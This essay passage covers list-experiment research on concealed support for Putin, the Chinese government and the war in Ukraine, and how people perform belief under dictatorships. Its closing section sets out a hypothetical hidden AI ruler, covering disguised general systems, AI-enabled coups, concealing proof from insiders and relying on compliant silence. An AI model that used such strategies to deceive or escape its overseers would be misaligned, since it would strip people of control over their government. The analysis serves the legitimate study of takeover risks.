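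*Is Putin's popularity real?* also estimates how far fear could have inflated the result. If everyone who saw Putin's name and answered "one" had in fact supported nobody on the list, his support that January would have been only 44 or 47 per cent, depending on the list. This is an extreme assumption, because at least a fifth of Russians said directly that they supported Putin and nobody else on the list. The political scientist Kirill Kalinin had found lower support with a similar method. The paper points out that he asked about "the President" without naming Putin, which may have brought in views of the government, and that he used a longer list with more varied items.

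When the team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, the gap between the two methods had widened to between 9 and 23 points. More people might have been lying because Russia had become more repressive, but the researchers had also asked about figures whom Russians had no obvious reason to fear discussing, such as the Cuban leader Fidel Castro.

| | Support when asked directly | Support estimated from lists |
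|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 79–81% |
| Castro, 2015 | 60% | 51% |
| Putin, March 2021 | 63% | 40–44% |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% |
| Alexei Navalny, March 2021 | 22% | 23% |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 55–63% |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 23–40% |

Few Russians can have been hiding their opinion of Castro, yet his figure fell as much as Putin's in the lists. Frye and colleagues therefore think that undercounting explains most of the gap between the lists and the polls, and that Putin was roughly as popular as the polls suggested, though they say they can't be definitive. Navalny, the opposition leader whom the authorities had just arrested, complicates this explanation because his figure did not fall. If the lists undercounted his support too, more people backed him than would say so, which makes sense because supporting him was dangerous.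 But undercounting may also vary between politicians, in which case we can't use the lists to measure how popular any of them was.

The figures for June 2022 are consistent with some concealed opposition, but not much. The gap was 21 points for Putin and 14 for Castro on lists of public figures, and 29 for Putin and 31 for Castro on lists of everyday statements. Each gap has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so Putin's hidden opponents could have been anywhere from nobody to somewhat more than a few per cent of the population.

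Support for the war looks less solid than support for the president. For *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war* (2022), Chapkovski and Schaub recruited 3,000 people in April 2022 through a Russian website that pays for small tasks. The harmless items on their list were cash payments to poor families, same-sex marriage and measures to prevent abortion, and the sensitive item was "the actions of the Russian armed forces in Ukraine". When asked directly, 68 per cent said they supported those actions, but the list estimate was 53 per cent. In the published version, *Solid support or secret dissent?* (2022), which uses different data, the figures were 71 and 61 per cent.

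A gap of 10 or 15 points is no larger than the one for Castro, so undercounting could explain much of it, but some evidence suggests that it doesn't explain all of it. Among people who disliked taking risks, support fell from 66 per cent to 46 per cent when they could answer through the list, while among people who liked risks the method made little difference. Miscounting should not depend on people's attitude to risk, unless cautious people read lists less carefully. The participants were younger, more urban and better educated than Russians in general, and Chapkovski and Schaub think that support in the whole population was probably higher.

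One can also look for concealment in more recent polls by comparing questions that differ in how risky they are to answer. Інше ТВ's *Чверть росіян відчувають гордість від війни* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, relays figures from a talk by Levada's Alexei Levinson. Approval of Putin rose from 63 per cent in September 2021 to 89 per cent in September 2025, then fell to 80 per cent a year later. The share who thought the country was on the right path rose from 48 per cent to about 70, then fell to 60. So approval of Putin lost about a third of its wartime gain, and satisfaction with the country's path lost nearly half. Levinson thinks people answer the question about the country more freely. That may explain the larger loss, but Russians might also sincerely blame ministers or governors for their troubles and not the president.

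Pollsters' choices of method complicate such comparisons. *After Putin approval rating hits wartime low, Russia's state pollster revises methodology* (Zadorozhnyy, 2026) reports that the state pollster VTsIOM relied on telephone interviews until Putin's approval fell to 65.6 per cent in April, then began doing half its interviews door to door in May. VTsIOM attributed the change to a shortage of respondents in some age groups, and said that communication restrictions and spam filters had made Russians more cautious.

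### Why the Chinese estimates disagree

In China, direct questions about the central government often produce approval above 90 per cent. Wenfang Tang ran the first list experiment with a nationally representative sample, using face-to-face interviews in 2012 and 2013, and found only 4 percentage points of overstatement. This suggested that nearly all of the approval was sincere. Later online studies found considerably more overstatement.

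*Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018) used four list experiments in a web survey and estimated that people overstated their support by 16 to 22 points. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) surveyed 1,602 internet users in spring 2018, just after China had removed the limit on presidential terms. Participants said how many of the groups on a list they trusted. Every list had neighbours, colleagues or schoolmates, drug users and the police, and some participants' lists also had the central or local government. A separate list tested support for removing the term limit. Other researchers surveyed roughly 2,000 internet users about Xi Jinping and the political system in June 2020, and roughly 2,000 again in November.

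| Year | What people supported or trusted | Asked directly | Estimated from a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Central government | 92% | 88% |
| 2018 | Central government | 90.4% | 76.7% |
| 2018 | Local government | 72.3% | 67% |
| 2018 | Removing the presidential term limit | 59.6% | about 37% |
| 2020 | Xi Jinping's leadership | about 95% | 65–70% |
| 2020 | China's system of government as the best | 85–89% | just over 50% |

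The 2020 surveys also asked people why they would not protest. Only 8 per cent of those who ruled it out said directly that they feared the consequences, but the list experiment put the share deterred by fear at nearly 40 per cent.

Some of the disagreement must come from differences in the questions. A person can trust the central government to do what is right without thinking China's system is the best available. The survey setting matters too. Someone facing an interviewer may count items on her fingers, which reveals her answers, whereas online she might worry about surveillance. Online samples are also younger and better educated. Another possibility is that people had more to hide in 2018 and 2020 than in 2012, since censorship and surveillance had increased.

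Nobody knows how much of the Chinese gaps is undercounting. If Chinese participants undercounted as much as Russians did with Castro, hidden opposition could be far smaller than the table suggests. It could also be larger, because some people probably did not trust the list to protect them, and the researchers who ran the 2020 surveys therefore treat their estimates as an upper limit on real support. Nicholson and Huang found a larger gap for the central government than for local government, which undercounting alone would not obviously produce, because both lists were equally long. But their estimate for local government is so imprecise that the difference might be due to chance.

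The studies also disagree about who conceals most. Robinson and Tannenberg found the most self-censorship among wealthy, urban, female and younger people, while the research on skipped questions found it among older people, poorer people and women. Both could be right, since a prosperous person with a career to protect might say she trusts the government when she doesn't, while a poor villager might just say he doesn't know.

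Despite these doubts, most of the list estimates put support for the Russian president or the Chinese government at around half the population or more. We therefore can't assume that private rejection is widespread in every country with compulsory praise. But these researchers asked about support and trust, not about belief in claims as absurd as Assad being the country's premier pharmacist. Nobody ran a list experiment in Syria under his rule either.

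### People who half believe

A list experiment assumes that people have definite opinions, which they either reveal or hide. In *Authoritarian Apprehensions*, Wedeen describes Syrians who may not fit this assumption. She uses a formula from psychoanalysis, "I know very well, but nevertheless", to describe people who see through an official promise but stay attached to it.

A young accountant in Damascus in 2009 might know that the president's relatives get the best contracts and that elections are a sham. She might also like the new cafés, hope for a flat of her own and enjoy thinking that the young president wants the same modern country she does. If a survey asked how many statements on a list she agreed with, and one was "I support the president", she might count it one day and leave it out another, answering honestly both times.

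This complicates Wedeen's earlier claim about disbelief but does not overturn it, since the accountant still wouldn't believe the line about the pharmacist.

Historians of the Soviet Union in the 1930s have argued about a similar problem using very different sources. In *Magnetic Mountain* (1995), a study of the new steel city of Magnitogorsk, Stephen Kotkin showed how residents learned to "speak Bolshevik", describing themselves and their work in the official vocabulary when they wanted a job, a room or a promotion. He thought that people did not have to believe but did have to take part as if they did, and that belief and disbelief could exist in the same person.

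Jochen Hellbeck went further in *Revolution on My Mind* (2006), a study of diaries from the same period. One diarist, Stepan Podlubny, lived in Moscow under a false identity because the authorities had condemned his family as kulaks, or rich peasants. In his diary he tried to turn himself into a proper Soviet citizen and treated his doubts as personal failings. Hellbeck concludes that such people used the official language to think about themselves, rather than as a mask.

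The secret police did read diaries, but Podlubny probably wasn't writing for them, since he recorded the secret of his origins, which would have been a strange thing to put in a document meant to prove his loyalty. But people who kept diaries about improving themselves were unusual, so his may not show what others believed. Sarah Davies found a great deal of angry talk about prices, privileges and officials in secret police and party reports from Leningrad in the 1930s. Informers were looking for such talk, so her sources probably lean towards hostility as much as Hellbeck's lean towards earnestness.

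### Can performance create belief?

Podlubny began by pretending to be a worker's son and ended up trying hard to become a good communist. Perhaps many people who recite official phrases for years come to mean them. Psychologists have proposed cognitive dissonance as a mechanism. Acting against one's own opinion is uncomfortable, and a person can relieve the discomfort by changing the opinion.

In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs, and then paid them to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Students who received one dollar later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than students who received twenty. Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that twenty dollars was a good enough excuse for lying, whereas the students paid one dollar had to persuade themselves that they hadn't really lied.

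If that is right, heavy coercion should create little belief. A soldier who would be beaten for reporting the wrong dream can explain his obedience by the threat, so he has no need to change his mind about Assad. Havel's greengrocer, who is threatened less openly, should be more likely to come to believe. But the theory has not held up well on this point. In a 2024 replication by Vaidis and colleagues across 39 laboratories, people wrote essays against their own views, and those who felt free to refuse changed their minds no more than those who had little choice. People who argued against their own views did shift more than people who wrote about something neutral, so perhaps even compelled performance can change opinion a little.

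Evidence from real autocracies is thin, and most of it concerns hearing official messages rather than repeating them. When Chapkovski and Schaub asked directly, 87 per cent of Russians who got their news mainly from television, and so heard the official line constantly, said they supported the war. In the list experiment, their support was about the same as everyone else's. They had apparently learned what to say without being persuaded. Similarly, the Chinese students who remembered most from their compulsory political courses were no more satisfied with the system than the others.

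*In Government We Trust*, by Huang, Intawan and Nicholson, tested automatic reactions by measuring how quickly Chinese participants linked the government with good or bad words. Participants showed an intuitive trust in their government that was unrelated to the trust they stated. More educated participants and city dwellers tended to show more intuitive trust but state less. Habit might explain this, since years of school ceremonies could leave people with a favorable automatic reaction even after they become critical. But they might also link "government" with "good" quickly because they learned early which answer is safe.

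In the Chinese surveys of 2020, graduates were 10 to 20 points more supportive than people who had left after the first years of secondary school, even when list questions hid their individual answers. Lessons and ceremonies could explain this difference, or the better jobs that graduates get. This evidence does not suggest that repetition makes people believe absurd claims, though it may make a government feel familiar and normal.

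### Disbelief, dislike and the wish for another order

A person can reject an official claim without disliking the ruler, or dislike the ruler without wanting a different political system. Nicholson and Huang found that most participants trusted the central government, even by the more cautious method, but found no majority for its most important decision of the year, removing the term limit. The young communist in Yakutsk who loved Pink Floyd criticised party bosses for misunderstanding communism.

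Russian opinion about the war is similarly mixed. According to Euromaidan Press' *Support for continuing war in Ukraine drops to record low among Russians*, 73 per cent told Levada in December 2025 that they supported the army's actions, while 66 per cent wanted peace talks and only 25 per cent wanted to fight on. In another Levada survey, 80 per cent said they would support Putin if he decided to end the war that week, but only 33 per cent if he also returned the annexed territories. Many people who say they support the war would apparently support Putin just as readily if he ended it, depending on the terms.
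Approval of Putin also need not extend to his party. *Total Recall?* (2026), a blog post sceptical of all Russian political polls, gives approval of 67.8 per cent for Putin in early April 2026 and about 27 per cent for United Russia.

Suppose that 95 per cent of Syrians in 1990 thought it absurd to call Assad the country's premier pharmacist, and that 60 per cent supported him. At least 55 per cent must then have done both (95 + 60 − 100). Wedeen could have been right that hardly anyone believed the cult's claims, even if a poll that people answered honestly would have found majority support for the president. A revolt would have had to begin among the other 40 per cent, who might have disagreed about whether they wanted free elections, an Islamic state or another military ruler.

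## What a hidden AI ruler would need people to believe

A Syrian who supported Assad and a neighbour who hated him could both think his titles absurd and still attend the same rally. Some researchers who study artificial intelligence worry that people may one day treat their own governments in a similar way. They describe a future in which AI systems make the important decisions while presidents, parliaments and courts keep their titles and ceremonies. If human regimes are any guide, an AI system could rule this way without deceiving everyone, as long as it made open dissent risky or pointless.

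This section is hypothetical. There is no evidence that an AI system secretly governs any country, and the evidence from Syria and the Soviet Union is about human rulers whom everyone could name.

### How decisions could move while titles stay

The best-known account, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), describes politicians who ask AI systems what laws to pass, then how to write them, and eventually what the existing law is. Elections continue and oversight boards still meet, but the boards need more AI to understand what they are overseeing. Governments hand over the work because AI does it faster and more cheaply, and because they fear falling behind rival states. This account involves no plot, and there may be no single ruler, so the only thing to expose may be that ministers no longer decide very much.

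*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario in which companies deliberately pass off general AI systems as narrow ones, which people think of as tools without goals of their own. Customers then entrust the disguised systems with ever broader aims, such as making a business profitable. But a system that must look narrow can't openly use all its abilities.

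A hidden AI ruler could also come to power through a coup begun by humans. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group could use AI to seize power without the many soldiers and officials whom earlier plotters needed. A commenter on their post replied that such a group would make it very easy for misaligned AI systems, meaning systems with aims their users did not intend, to take power. The plotters would have to trust the AI with the coup and could not easily use other people to control it. If the commenter is right, the plotters might appear to rule while the AI held power.

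None of this shows that people could never undo the arrangement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power is not in itself permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available ways of correcting the concentration of power would fail. The literature on acting "as if" suggests how one of them, public protest, might fail.

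### The argument and its weakest step

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can comply with institutions that they think are hollow.
2. They keep complying because they expect dissent to be costly or futile, and because they see others comply.
3. An AI system with enough control over a government could maintain those conditions.
4. Therefore, widespread suspicion that an AI system is in charge need not end its rule.

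The first premise has good support. The engineers at the Komsomol meeting voted for a resolution they had hardly heard, and Syrians chanted titles they found ridiculous. Surveys in Russia and China suggest that fewer people reject their governments than outsiders often assume, but this doesn't contradict the premise, which is only that people *can* comply without believing.

The evidence for the second premise is mixed. The premise fits the crowds in Leipzig, but students in Hong Kong became less likely to march when they heard that more of their fellow students would. It also leaves out people who are content. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a scenario set around 2049, suggests that a decision by an AI system pursuing a known objective may look more legitimate than the same decision by an official using her own judgment. The difference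 would be greatest where the subject is too complex for anyone to check. If so, many people might sincerely accept AI rule, and an AI ruler would have less need for fear or a façade.

There is no direct evidence for the third premise, because no AI system has held such control. The closest evidence comes from human rulers who have used AI against protest.

### What surveillance AI has done for human rulers

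The most careful study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), examined facial recognition in China during the 2010s by combining records of unrest with government purchasing contracts. It found that local police bought more facial recognition after unrest, which makes the technology's effect hard to measure. A simple comparison might suggest that facial recognition causes protests, because the places with the most unrest buy the most of it.

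The researchers got around this by using the weather. Rain and thunder affect whether people gather, particularly on days when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. Weather that usually favours unrest produced less of it where the police already had more facial recognition. One standard deviation more of the technology reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, and combining it with high-resolution cameras cut the effect in half. Cameras alone did not reduce it. AI bought by other government departments had no clear effect either, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects richer or better-run local governments.

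The estimate of a quarter is imprecise. Given its standard error, the true effect could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to a reduction of about half. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not think China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

Later research has not settled how much surveillance deters protest. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for a sociology conference in August 2026, says the findings are inconsistent partly because researchers treat different technologies as one thing. Visible cameras lead people to restrain themselves or move out of view, whereas identifying people lets the authorities intervene. This matters for a hidden ruler because deterrence depends on what people believe, while police can stop someone on his way to the square whatever he believes.

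Chinese firms are working on ways to intervene earlier. The *Digital Rights Report* (2026) from Human Rights in China describes documents indicating that Geedge Networks is developing tools to estimate a person's "political risk" before they have taken any public action. The tools would draw on the person's internet activity, location and phone records.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, doubt that such predictions can work well across a whole population. Suppose a system is 99 per cent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch nearly all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police will create new grievances if they pursue everyone flagged, but a stricter standard would miss some real opponents.

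The two political scientists say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. That seems too strong. A system that was 99.99 per cent accurate would flag about 100 innocent people, which a government could probably tolerate. Their better argument is that people change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for.

When citizens hide their opinions, their behaviour also becomes less useful for training a government's AI, and more repression makes the problem worse. Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. According to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), Yang tested the idea on 10 million posts from the Chinese network Weibo, using a real social media company's model for scoring political sensitivity, and found that bad data can cripple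 automated censorship. A government could add posts from freer platforms abroad to its training data, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that political discussion inside China often uses quite different language.

When citizens act "as if" they believe in a regime, they make it look strong to one another, but they also make it harder for the regime to know what they think. An AI ruler that learned about the public from this behaviour could misjudge them, as Assad may have misjudged his soldiers. It might learn more from private messages, though people who suspect their messages are being read will become careful in them too.

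### A ruler that cannot advertise itself

All the governments in these studies wanted citizens to know who was in charge. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a "panopticon bluff", named after a prison designed so that inmates never know whether the guard is watching. People who think the state monitors everything obey even where it has no surveillance. The bluff weakens when people see the system fail or learn that someone has abused it. In 2022, for example, officials in Henan province reportedly abused the COVID health code system by turning depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about frozen bank accounts.

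Wedeen's argument is hard to extend to a hidden AI ruler, mainly because Assad's portraits and rallies worked by showing everyone that he could command obedience. A ruler that has to stay hidden can't openly display its power in this way.

A hidden AI ruler could still advertise the institutions it hides behind. The police could hold parades and the government could boast about its cameras, and people would learn that resistance was dangerous without learning who gave the orders. But they would then be obeying what they took to be a human government, for whatever reasons people normally obey one. How much acting "as if" could help the ruler depends on how much people know.

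| Stage | What people think | What would keep the arrangement going |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Human officials decide | Deception |
| Privately suspected | AI may decide, but others seem not to think so | Deception about the proof, and silence among those who suspect |
| Known to all but unsaid | AI decides, and everyone else knows it too | The cost or futility of dissent, and the sight of others complying |

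Suppose an AI system in a housing ministry secretly chooses who gets a flat. At first, an official there thinks the minister makes the choices, and she carries them out because voters elected his party. She believes in the minister's authority, so she isn't just acting "as if" she did. Applause at his speeches shows that people have been fooled, and the AI's hidden rule depends entirely on their staying fooled.

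After three years she notices that the minister has never changed a recommendation. She says nothing and keeps applauding, so she has begun to act "as if". But her colleagues can infer much less from her applause than a Syrian's neighbours could from his chant, because many people sincerely think that ministers make decisions. She takes her colleagues for believers, and they will probably take her for one, so the whole office may stay quiet through pluralistic ignorance.

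A leaked document or one frank conversation could end this kind of silence, so at this stage the hidden ruler would still need to conceal the proof. The many false rumours about secret rulers might help, because a true one would be hard to tell apart from them. The official could then tell herself, as some Syrians may have done in 2011, that nobody really knew.

False suspicion could also have real effects. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a philosopher's critique of scenarios like Kulveit's, Jedlička (2026) recalls the sociological principle that people respond to how they interpret a situation. A healthy bank will fail if enough customers think it is about to. Similarly, people who wrongly believed that an unremovable AI system already ran the country might stop voting or complaining, even though ministers still made the decisions.

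In the last stage, everyone in the ministry knows that the AI decides, and the official still drafts a press release that begins "The minister has decided". Her colleagues can see that she doesn't believe it, much as the Komsomol secretary knew that the man with the novel hadn't listened. The claim that humans decide is now the absurd one, and each repetition shows that people will go along with it. Wedeen's account fits this stage well, but by then the AI ruler is hidden only in the sense that nobody mentions it. Kulveit's scenario might reach this stage without a secret one first, since nobody in it has to hide anything.

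People could also rebel without knowing who governs them. Jedlička complains that gradual scenarios treat the public as onlookers and leave out collective action. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and writers in the United States have more recently gone on strike over AI. They were objecting to harm they could see. An AI system that allocated flats badly would therefore face angry tenants even if its rule stayed completely secret.

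However, Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' effect was often short-lived. He also expects AI to gain defenders, such as workers and companies whose income depends on it. They would not need to act "as if" either, because they would have their own reasons to want the arrangement to last.

### Soldiers who refuse and insiders who suspect

Whether angry tenants could bring down a government would depend partly on who enforced its orders. In Leipzig the security forces held back, and in Syria in 2024 many soldiers left their posts. Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on human police and soldiers limits a government in two ways. It can't do too much harm to the people it recruits from, and individual officers may refuse an order. Automated police and soldiers would weaken both limits, and protesters might no longer be safer in a larger crowd.

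Kulveit and colleagues argue for this but do not measure it. They offer no comparison of countries showing how often such refusals have saved people or how much automation would make refusals irrelevant.

Today's surveillance states still depend on many people. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* describes China's dense network of neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), which summarises Han Zhang's work, adds that rulers have relied on local police and other street-level workers to act on surveillance data but could hardly observe whether they were patrolling. A policeman who sympathised with protesters could do his job badly. Software that also tracked the policeman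 would make this harder, even if robots never replaced him.

There are small signs that facial recognition is replacing some police work. In *AI-tocracy*, police departments that had bought it hired fewer people a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. But these departments were still far from doing without patrol officers.

Iran relied on human force to suppress protests in January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, street cameras had failed to make women obey the dress code and did not stop millions of people from protesting in all 31 provinces. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the two political scientists say the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Foreign militiamen are perhaps the nearest human equivalent of automated enforcers, because they are less likely to have relatives in the crowd. If so, rulers could already get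 some of the benefits of automated enforcement by paying foreign fighters.

An AI system that controlled reliable automated forces might therefore survive open opposition that would have brought down Honecker. But until it acquired those forces, it would be in a weaker position than most dictators. It would depend on engineers, officials and officers to run its computers, fund it and carry out its decisions. These people would also be the most likely to notice that something was wrong.

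The threshold model fits such insiders poorly. An engineer or a minister who suspects that an AI system has taken over decisions may be able to start an inquiry or withdraw the system's authority without waiting for others to dissent first. She might hesitate because her company would lose money or a rival country would get ahead, and Kulveit and colleagues expect such incentives to be strong. But dissent would not yet be very dangerous for her, and it would not be pointless.

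Acting "as if" therefore explains how an AI ruler might keep power much better than it explains how one could get it. While the system still needed the insiders, it would have to keep them from suspecting it or give them reasons to carry on regardless. A human ruler could provide such reasons. Officials who would never knowingly automate the police for an AI system might do it for a president, and by the time they suspected that he no longer gave the orders, the police might be able to operate without them.
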